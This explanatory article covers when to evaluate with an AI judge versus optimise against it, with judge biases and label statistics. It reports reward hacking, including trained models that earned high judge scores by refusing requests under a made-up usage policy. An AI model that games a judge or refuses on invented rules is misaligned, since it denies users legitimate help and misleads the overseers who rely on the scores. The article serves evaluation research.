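# When to pay for gold labels and optimisation against an AI judge, and when to use the judge only for evaluation

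## What is the difference between evaluating with a judge and optimising against it?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use one mainly for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a fair summary or a tactful letter of condolence. A short program can't check fairness or tact the way it can check a sum, and people who can assess them are slow and expensive. A judge reads the request and the answer, applies any instructions it has about quality, and returns a verdict cheaply enough to be used thousands of times.

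A developer can use a judge's verdicts to measure a model by collecting its answers to a fixed set of prompts and reporting the average score. The developer can also optimise against the verdicts by changing the model, or picking among its outputs, so that the scores go up. The judge and its instructions can be identical in both cases, but optimisation demands more of the judge than measurement does. The developer often also has to pay for trusted verdicts, from experts or another reliable source, to correct the judge.

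### Judges, gold labels and policies

Judges take two common forms. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions, sometimes including a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of which the judge marks as met or not met). A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, and developers train it on records of which answer a labeller preferred. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls both "LLM-judges". A verdict can be pointwise, such as the integer from 0 to 9 that the paper's judges assign to a single answer, or pairwise, where the judge picks the better of two answers.

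Reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model scores answer A at r(A) and answer B at r(B), the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions match the labellers' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions.

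A gold label is a verdict that the developer treats as true for a given purpose. It can come from an expert, a rule-based check such as running a program's tests, or, in simulations, a stronger model. The label may still be wrong. If a developer checks a judge against a physician's verdict on a medical answer, that verdict is the gold label, even if another physician would disagree with it.

The policy is the model that the developer is training or selecting. During optimisation, the judge's score becomes a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. In the formal model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), every pair of prompt and answer has a gold reward that nobody observes, and the developer has only a proxy fitted to M pairwise comparisons.

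### Five uses, in order of pressure

A judge's scores have several uses between simply being reported and being used for a full training run. These uses differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the scores shape what the system produces.

Reporting a judge's score applies no optimisation pressure, because it doesn't change the model. Choosing among a few finished models applies a little. If a developer compares four candidates and releases the top scorer, any of the four could win because the judge overrated it.

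Best-of-n optimises more strongly against the judge. The policy writes n answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, but the judge's scores determine the choice at every prompt, and n can be large. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study whose design most later experiments copy, tested n up to 60,000.

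Reinforcement learning against a fixed judge changes the model's weights, often over hundreds of steps that each build on the last. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the large-scale reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the score through the judge's errors rather than through better answers. DeepSeek instead based the reward on rule-based checks of accuracy and format, and added model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety only at a later stage.

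Optimisation goes furthest when it is done in repeated rounds with fresh gold labels. The developer trains the policy for a while, buys labels on its current outputs, retrains the judge, and repeats. The policy may change a lot in total, but each version of the judge has to supervise only part of that change.

Judge-only evaluation means using a judge's scores to measure models, without training or repeatedly searching against those scores. Repeated search is excluded because a loop can go wrong even without training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one language model that rates a codebase from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, while an optimiser model keeps rewriting the rater's instructions and retains whichever version scores best. In an early prototype, the optimiser's rewrite left the rater with nothing to grade against, and it returned loose prose with none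 of the expected rating fields. The paper still treats LLM judges as the only scalable option for semantic evaluation, but it recommends that inside a closed loop a mechanical check should be able to overrule a judge's approval, and never the reverse.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. Suppose a policy has two possible answers to a prompt, one short and one long, and at first gives each half the time. Training then shifts it to the long answer 90% of the time. The divergence is the sum, over both answers, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. Here that is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

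A policy that has not changed has a divergence of zero. If it started with an even split and now always gives the long answer, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum from that starting point. If it had started by giving the long answer one time in a hundred, always giving it would raise the divergence to ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Large values arise when training makes rare outputs common, and a judge has had the least exposure to rare outputs.

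For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and about 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, the divergence grows during training, and developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward, or limit it, to keep the policy close to where it started. Divergence is a useful measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve quality and to degrade it. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without changing the proxy score or the true quality.

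### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train a policy on a judge's scores.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Liu and colleagues used 8.
2. The judge scores every answer in the group.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
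4. An update to the weights makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and an optional KL term pulls the policy back towards a reference model.

If a judge scores four answers to one prompt 4, 5, 5 and 8, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, so GRPO's advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. A judge that was two points too generous on every answer would give 6, 7, 7 and 10, and the advantages would be the same. A uniform bias therefore does no harm in GRPO, although it would make a reported average wrong. GRPO needs a judge that orders and spaces the answers to one prompt correctly.

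Ties are a problem for the same reason. When every answer in a group gets the same score, each advantage is zero and the prompt gives no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) notes this limitation for tasks that are too easy or too hard. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures a judge's usefulness in training separately from its accuracy, partly by counting tied pairs and groups where all the scores are the same. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the judge's single integer score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each.

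Near-ties have the opposite effect. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 give the top answer an advantage of +1.73, slightly more than the 8 earned in the earlier group. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a one-point gap influence the policy as much as a larger gap would, and if that one point was a judging error, the policy moves towards the error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this normalisation among GRPO's biases and mentions a proposal to drop it.

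### One round of active preference optimisation

GRPO against a fixed judge needs no new gold labels, whereas active preference optimisation buys more in each round. In a round, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt in a batch. An acquisition function, a rule for ranking candidate pairs by how useful a label on them should be, selects the pairs to label. An expert or another gold source then marks the better answer in each pair. The developer adds the new labels to those from earlier rounds, refits the judge on the full set, and trains the policy against it. The updated policy generates the candidates for the next round.

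*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) defines active preference learning in much the same terms, but trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. It uses a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

The literature on such loops conflates two ideas that a developer can use separately: choosing which pairs to label, and labelling what the current policy produces. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, choose pairs using a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, but the answers come from a fixed pool of 30 open-weight models rather than the policy in training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, sample from the latest policy in every round and label a pair of answers per prompt with no selection rule. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is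 Hard to Beat*, test the value of selection alone by taking all answers from the current policy and comparing pairs chosen by a rule with pairs chosen at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) selects prompts instead. A result about "active" labelling may therefore concern any of these, and evidence that fresh labels help does not show that a selection rule helps.

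### Why the same error is noise in an average and a target for an optimiser

Suppose a judge overrates any answer with an invented citation by three points, and 1% of a policy's answers contain one. The error raises the policy's measured average quality by only 0.03 points, and errors in the other direction may cancel it.

When the same judge picks the best of n answers, one with an invented citation will often win because it gets three extra points. The chance that the group contains at least one such answer is 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100. Reinforcement learning increases the error further, because each update makes the winning pattern more frequent, and so more likely to appear in the next group. If this continues until every answer has an invented citation, the judge's average score will be three points too high. The error grows without any change in the judge, because the policy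 produces more of the answers that the judge overrates.

Not all errors behave like this. Gao and colleagues distinguish several forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the mildest form, the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, so picking high-scoring answers partly selects for luck. If quality and noise are both normally distributed, the share of any extra score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

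Systematic errors on unfamiliar outputs are more dangerous. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They attribute overoptimisation, the stage at which quality falls as the proxy reward rises, mainly to errors of this type. Best-of-n will select a one-off fluke as readily as a recurring flaw, whereas reinforcement learning mostly amplifies recurring flaws, because only those are reinforced repeatedly.

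### What each use costs

Three expenses come up: judge calls, gold labels and training compute. The uses differ mostly in how often each one falls due.

| Use of the judge | Judge calls | Gold labels | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a score | One per answer | A sample, to check or correct the judge | None |
| Choosing among a few models | One per answer per model | A sample from each candidate | None |
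| Best-of-n | n per prompt, for as long as the system runs | A sample, ideally of winning answers | None for the policy |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed judge | One per sampled answer at every step | Once, to fit or check the judge | For the policy |
| Repeated rounds | As above, in every round | A new batch in every round | For the policy and the judge, in every round |

Judge calls can use more compute in training than expected. Liu and colleagues used judges that reason at length before scoring. They needed four nodes of eight processors each to train the policy and another four to run the judge, and a run of 1,200 steps took around 120 hours.

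### Using a stronger model as the truth

Finding out whether optimisation against a judge has improved a policy or only its score requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training. This is very expensive with human labels because the effects are small, each estimate needs many labels, and fitting a curve needs many estimates. Gao and colleagues used a simulation instead. They treated a large reward model's scores as true quality, used that model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models only, while tracking the score from the large one, the gold judge. Later studies used the same design with different components.

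| Study | Gold judge | Judges used for optimisation | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 6 billion parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | 1.2 and 6 billion |
| Wolf and colleagues | Reward model, 7 billion | 70 and 160 million | 410 million |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model | 1.7 to 14 billion | 4 to 8 billion |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward model, 70 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 4 billion |

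The design gives researchers unlimited gold labels and a fixed ground truth. It leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. Human labellers can prefer an answer that only looks right, and a policy can exploit them just as it exploits a judge. Gao and colleagues also worry that reward models resemble one another. If a small judge and a large one share blind spots, a policy that exploits them loses nothing on the gold score, so the simulation would understate the damage. Their gold model labelled every pair without noise, unlike any human panel, whereas Aouad and colleagues used both noisy and clean labels.

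The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the worry about the gold judge is practical. Some of the models they trained earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b by refusing the user's request, citing a made-up usage policy, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which is the default judge of a public benchmark and was not used in the training.

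## How well do judges measure quality when nothing is trained on their scores?

A judge can measure quality more easily when the answers it reads haven't been optimised to win its approval. It still makes mistakes, and developers usually check for them only by measuring how often its verdicts match human ones. A judge can agree with humans often and still misstate a model's score by many points.

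### Agreement and bias

Take the simplest case, where every answer is either right or wrong and the judge marks it as one or the other. The agreement rate is the share of answers on which the judge and the gold label match. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Judge bias is the average score a model gets from the judge minus the average it gets from gold labels. If the model's true score is b, then:

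- agreement = 1 − (1 − b) × false-positive rate − b × false-negative rate
- bias = (1 − b) × false-positive rate − b × false-negative rate

Both kinds of mistake lower agreement, but they offset each other in the bias. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 90 of them. The judge's ten mistakes can be all of one kind or a mix of both.

| The judge's ten mistakes | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Reported score |
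|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts ten wrong answers | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Accepts five wrong answers, rejects five right ones | 25% | 6.25% | 80% |
| Rejects ten right answers | 0% | 12.5% | 70% |

The agreement rate is 90% in every row, but only the middle row gives the model its true score.

### How far apart two models must be

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with gold labels at rate r, the bias in a model's measured score can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. (An upward bias of that size requires a true score of at most r, and a downward one requires a true score of at least 1 − r.) The judge may overrate one model and underrate another, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r).

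If a judge agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time on each model, the gap it reports between two models can be off by up to 20 points. It might give 90% to a model whose true score is 80% and 85% to a rival whose true score is 95%, ranking the worse model first. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that a developer would need more than 99% agreement on every model in the comparison to be sure of the order.

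This is a worst case, and real judges may be far from it. If a judge has the same false-positive and false-negative rates on every model, a model with true score b gets a reported score of the false-positive rate plus b × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate). With rates of 20% and 5%, models with true scores of 70% and 80% get 72.5% and 80%. The gap shrinks by a quarter, but the order stays the same, as it always does when the two rates add up to less than 100%. Rankings can go wrong when the error rates differ between models, and an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether they do.

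### When the models are better than the judge

The rates can change if the models become more accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that marks yes-or-no questions by answering them itself and checking whether the model gave the same answer. They assume that every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, and some others.

When a question has only two possible answers and the judge gets it wrong, the judge accepts a model's wrong answer and rejects a right one. If a model errs only on questions the judge also gets wrong, its reported score is therefore the judge's accuracy plus the model's error rate. With a judge that is 80% accurate, a model with 90% accuracy scores 90%, one with 95% scores 85%, and a perfect one scores 80%, so the judge ranks the three in reverse order of accuracy.

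Dorner and colleagues illustrated this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They had GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the exam, mark Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious, strictly better versions, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, marked the top ten models on a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. The ranking from its marks was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. With four options, a judge and a model can both be wrong and still disagree, which weakens the effect.

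Those models are long out of date, but the argument depends on how capable the judge is relative to the model, not on how capable either is. It applies to any new model that surpasses its judge on a task that is as hard to mark as to do. It is weaker where marking is much easier than doing the task, for instance because the judge has a detailed checklist.

### How well current judges agree with people

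*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent measurement, with about 541,000 verdicts collected from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges compared paired answers from three datasets: MT-Bench, which records which chatbot answer experts preferred; JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The table gives raw agreement for five of the judges. Position bias is how far the win rate of answers in a given position is from 50% when the judge sees every pair in both orders.

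| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% | 19.2 points |

The judges look nearly interchangeable on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench, where random guessing would be right half the time, they range from excellent to barely useful. A developer who picked Llama 3.3 70B for its MT-Bench result could not tell from that result how widely the judges differ on JudgeBench. Even if the highest agreement in the study, 96.4%, held for every model being compared, it would guarantee the correct order only for models more than about seven points apart.

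Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement overstates how well judges perform because some matches occur by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. On MT-Bench, kappa ranges from 0.38 to 0.51, while raw agreement ranges from 79% to 85%. Chance doesn't explain the whole difference, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally likely. Raw agreement excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them, so the low kappas probably also reflect the judges' difficulty with ties. The study turned off built-in reasoning in the judges that have it, and their results could differ with it on.

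It is harder for judges to match human annotators' graded scores than their pairwise choices. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had judges rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text reproduced its source data. On 108 texts that the researchers had not used to tune the prompt, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each gave the same score as the human annotators about 70% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did so 48% of the time, even though the researchers had used that model to tune the prompt.

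Results vary even more across tasks and judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models that run on local hardware had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings, and their scores were too high by an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security breaches, reports a correlation of 0.96 between its judges and a human expert. The judges and the expert marked specific checkpoints under a shared rubric, which leaves less to taste than deciding which answer is better. However, the comparison used only one expert, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed.

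### Consistency, position and length

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating a mistake. Norman and colleagues reran 16 judges three to five times at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness. Reliability across runs averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, at 0.99, yet it had the worst position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time regardless of which answer was there.

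Swapping the order of the two answers is a better test. After a swap, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Length bias, a common complaint about earlier judges, was almost absent. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues used a single comparison prompt on MT-Bench and warn that the result may not hold under other instructions.

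### Self-preference

Judges often favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight models ranked a set of eight answers to medical questions that included its own. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the rest of the panel did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges did this, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. Answer quality can't explain the gap, because the judge and the rest of the panel were ranking the same answer.

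Some apparent self-preference comes from judges' inability to solve the problems they grade. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model, and its own wrong answers tend to be on those same problems. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this with a baseline from models of matched capability. Measured self-preference then fell by almost 99% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU a strong signal remained, and it fell below statistical significance for only 4 of the 11 models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that, similarly, a raw score difference in favour of models from the judge's own family can mix bias with real quality.

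If a judge recognises and favours its own style, a judge from another developer should help, but if it accepts its own mistakes because it can't detect them, the replacement must be better at the task. In *SecRespond*, no judge gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family, which may be another benefit of narrow checkpoints.

### When removing a bias removes real differences

Developers often try to correct a judge by telling it to ignore presentation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested such instructions on pairs of answers that differed in whether they displayed source labels and citation marks. Some pairs had identical content, drawn from the HotpotQA question set. With plain instructions, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Source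 labels produced nearly the full effect, but extra length alone did not.

Stricter instructions suppressed this preference, and the judges correctly declared ties. They did worse on another 100 pairs, in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. When the instructions put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer in 71.5% of comparisons and called a tie in the other 28.5%. DeepSeek called a tie in 21%. Under the strictest wording, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer in only 2% of comparisons.

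A check on obvious errors would have missed this, because the same judges were at least 93% accurate on pairs where one answer was plainly wrong. The ties also distort reported win rates. If a tie counts as half a win, Claude's 28.5% tie rate would lower a true win rate of 100% to about 86% on pairs where neither answer is plainly wrong.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost detail with two calls. The first strips out the citations and records each answer's conclusion, supporting steps and omissions, and the second compares the records. The three judges then chose the complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons, but the method cost five to six times as much as a single call. Zhao and colleagues concede that the first call does part of the judging, since it lists what is missing.

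### How reliable are the gold labels?

In all these figures, the human label counts as correct. If experts mislabel one answer in ten at random, a flawless judge will agree with them only 90% of the time. And on many questions, competent raters disagree without either being wrong.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the question differently, make mistakes, or find several answers reasonable and have to choose one. The third can change a label even when no rater changes their mind. Suppose 30% of raters consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it harmless, and 40% think either answer is defensible. If everyone in the last group answers "toxic" when forced to choose, the majority label is toxic with 70% of the vote, but if they all answer "harmless", it is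 harmless by the same margin.

When an item has more than one reasonable answer, a judge may choose a different one from people and look inaccurate as a result. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity and found that the model with the best agreement by conventional measures performed 34% worse than the model they selected after allowing for ambiguity. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use.

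Researchers often treat agreement between humans as the ceiling for a judge. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) does so after finding that its judge matched three human raters about as well as they matched one another. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the human figure is the average correlation between pairs of raters, while the judge's is its correlation with the raters' consensus, which is less noisy than any one rater. If individual raters correlate with one another at 0.5, a fourth rater of the same quality would correlate at about 0.61 with the average of the other three. A judge whose correlation with the consensus only equals the raters' pairwise correlation is therefore somewhat worse than another human rater would be.

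Much of the remaining disagreement between judges is about which qualities matter most. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Pairs of judges agreed 74.0% of the time on which answer was better overall and 88.2% of the time on individual attributes. On 23 cases, seven human raters also agreed less overall (62.1%) than on attributes (92.3%), but the researchers had picked most of those cases because models disagreed about them.

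Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights for them from the reference labels in each dataset. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, so part of the apparent error came from how the judges weighted the attributes. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another, so whether a preference for longer answers counts as an error or as good judgment depends on the source of the labels. Weighting doesn't explain all the disagreement between judges, because when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time.

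### Which errors cancel when models are compared

A comparison subtracts one model's score from another's, so errors that affect both equally cancel. A judge that is 23 points too generous to every model will still rank them correctly. Leniency on particular prompts also cancels if all the models answer the same prompts. What matters then is how accurately the judge scores differences between answers to the same prompt, which the within-prompt correlation measures. Using more prompts reduces the effect of random inconsistency, and position bias largely cancels when the judge sees each pair in both orders.

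A judge's errors don't cancel out when they depend on which model wrote the answer, and adding more prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain. For example, a judge that favours citations gives an advantage to models that display them. When judges favour their own answers, the choice of judge can decide which model wins. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that five judges put three different models first on MT-Bench, and that Qwen, as a judge, placed itself in a tie for first although the panel ranked it last. On MindEval, a benchmark with field-specific rubrics, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order.

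Using several judges reduces the effect of errors that only one of them makes. In the medical study, a model ranked solely by itself would gain 1.22 positions, but in an average over all eight judges its own vote would lift it by only about 0.15. Using several judges doesn't correct mistakes they share, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) found that the majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of items from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, and on 23% of MMLU items. The paper also introduces a method for estimating, without labels, which verdicts are risky. Even in the half of the Chatbot Arena items that this method rated safest, the majority was wrong about one time in five.

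The faithfulness study by Kochelka and colleagues shows how such an error can look like a real effect. It tested whether models reproduce data less faithfully when the data contradict known facts. False data lowered faithfulness by 0.18 points on the five-point scale in DeepSeek's scores, but by only 0.05 in Kimi K3's. DeepSeek's scores had been within one point of the human ones 81% of the time on the tuning sample, which did not reveal a problem. Kimi was the better judge, but it too scored more generously than the annotators, by 0.35 points on true data and 0.16 on false data. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the effect found with Kimi's scores, so the judge's bias could account for the whole effect. Only human labels from both conditions could reveal this, so a developer needs a sample of them from each model or condition to estimate such a bias and subtract it.

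## How many gold labels does an evaluation need?

If a developer evaluates a model without a judge, by buying gold labels for n randomly chosen answers, the standard error of the measured score is √(b(1 − b)/n), where b is the model's true score. With a true score of 70% and 400 labels, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, so the measured score will usually fall within about 4.6 points of the true score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

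A judge's scores are cheap but can be biased. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method published in *Science* in 2023, measures this bias with the gold labels and reduces random error with the judge's many scores.

### The PPI estimate, step by step

1. The judge scores N answers that have no gold labels.
2. The developer draws another n answers at random from the same model and prompts, and gets both a gold label and a judge's score for each.
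3. On these n answers, the judge's average minus the gold average estimates the judge's bias.
4. Subtracting that bias from the judge's average on the N answers gives the PPI estimate.

Suppose the judge's average score is 76% on 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 400 labelled answers, the judge's average is 77% and the gold average is 71%. The judge's estimated bias is therefore 6 points, and subtracting it from 76% gives a PPI estimate of 70%.

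However bad the judge is, the estimate is correct on average, because the bias that enters in the first step drops out in the last. A bad judge costs precision instead. The variance of the estimate has two parts:

- variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(gold − judge) / n

More judge calls shrink only the first part. The second part depends on how much the gap between judge and gold label varies from answer to answer, and only more gold labels or a better judge can shrink it.

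If a judge accepts 28% of wrong answers and rejects 12% of right ones, its mistakes cancel on a model with a true score of 70%, and its average is exactly right. The developer doesn't know that and still has to estimate the bias. The judge disagrees with the gold label on 16.8% of answers, so Var(gold − judge) is 0.168, while the variance of the gold labels is 0.21. With 400 gold labels and unlimited judge calls, the standard error falls from 2.29 points to 2.05, which is what 500 gold labels would give without a judge.

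If an equally unbiased judge disagreed with the gold labels on more than 21% of answers, PPI would be less precise than the gold labels alone. A tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

- estimate = gold average on n + λ × (judge's average on N − judge's average on n)

A random sample of 400 answers may happen to be better than usual. If so, the judge's average will probably be higher on those 400 than on the rest, and the term in brackets pulls the estimate back down. With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance is smallest when λ equals the covariance of judge and gold scores divided by (1 + n/N) × Var(judge). Substituting that value gives:

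- variance = Var(gold)/n × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between judge and gold scores. The factor in brackets is never above 1, so with the best λ the estimate is at least as precise as one from the gold labels alone. But the developer has to estimate λ from the same labels, and with very few of them this may not hold.

### What each label is worth

When N is much larger than n, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the judge. The n gold labels therefore give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) gold labels would without the judge. The table applies this to 400 labels and a true score of 70%.

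| Correlation ρ | Value of each label | 400 labels are worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 440 | 2.2 points |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 625 | 1.8 points |
| 0.71 | 2.02 | about 800 | 1.6 points |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | about 2,100 | 1.0 point |

The judge in the example has a correlation of exactly 0.6, so tuning (with λ = 0.6) makes the 400 labels equivalent to 625 labels instead of 500. Getting most of this benefit doesn't take many judge calls. With 4,000 judged answers, the labels are equivalent to about 595, and with 40,000, about 620.

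A judge's rate of agreement with the gold labels is a poor guide to its correlation with them. Suppose a model's true score is 95% and a judge accepts 95% of answers at random. The judge will be unbiased and agree with the gold labels 90.5% of the time, but its correlation with them is zero, so it adds no information. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can be unbiased and useless in this way at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%.

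### Separating two models

Comparing two models takes many more labels than scoring one. If both models score about 70% and the developer labels n answers from each, on separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.21/n). A gap of 2 points equals two standard errors when n is about 4,200. Even then, a real gap of 2 points would pass that threshold only about half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 8,200 labels per model.

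With unlimited calls to a judge whose correlation with the gold labels is 0.71, the evaluation needs about 2,100 labels instead of 4,200. The developer has to pay for these labels again for every new model, because judge bias varies between models.

Giving both models the same prompts can save more gold labels than using a judge does. Suppose only the better model is right on 6% of prompts and only the other is right on 4%. The variance of the difference per prompt is then about 0.10, compared with 0.42 if each model gets separate prompts, and about 1,000 labels per model are enough to make the 2-point difference equal to two standard errors. The value of adding a judge then depends on how well its labels correlate with the gold labels within each prompt.

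Dorner and colleagues derive the λ values that make such a comparison as precise as possible. They warn that the best values change from one pair of models to the next, so a model can get several scores, and the pairwise results may not form a consistent ranking.

### Why a weaker judge can at most double the labels

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers a judge whose agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding its labels can at most double the effective number of gold labels.

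An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model is right on 95% of answers and the judge's verdict is also correct on 95%. The hard part of measuring the model is finding its rare mistakes, so the most useful judge catches them all and errs only by rejecting right answers. It then rejects 10% of answers, half of which are right. Every answer it accepts is right, so only the rejected answers leave any uncertainty about the gold label. The remaining variance is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 without the judge, so each gold label is as informative as 1.9 labels would be without the judge.

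The proof generalises this reasoning by holding the agreement rate and the true score fixed while varying how the judge's mistakes divide between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The squared correlation, ρ², peaks when the judge either accepts or rejects every wrong answer. It is at most 1/9 if the judge accepts them all, and approaches 1/2 if the judge rejects them all and both the model and the judge approach perfection.

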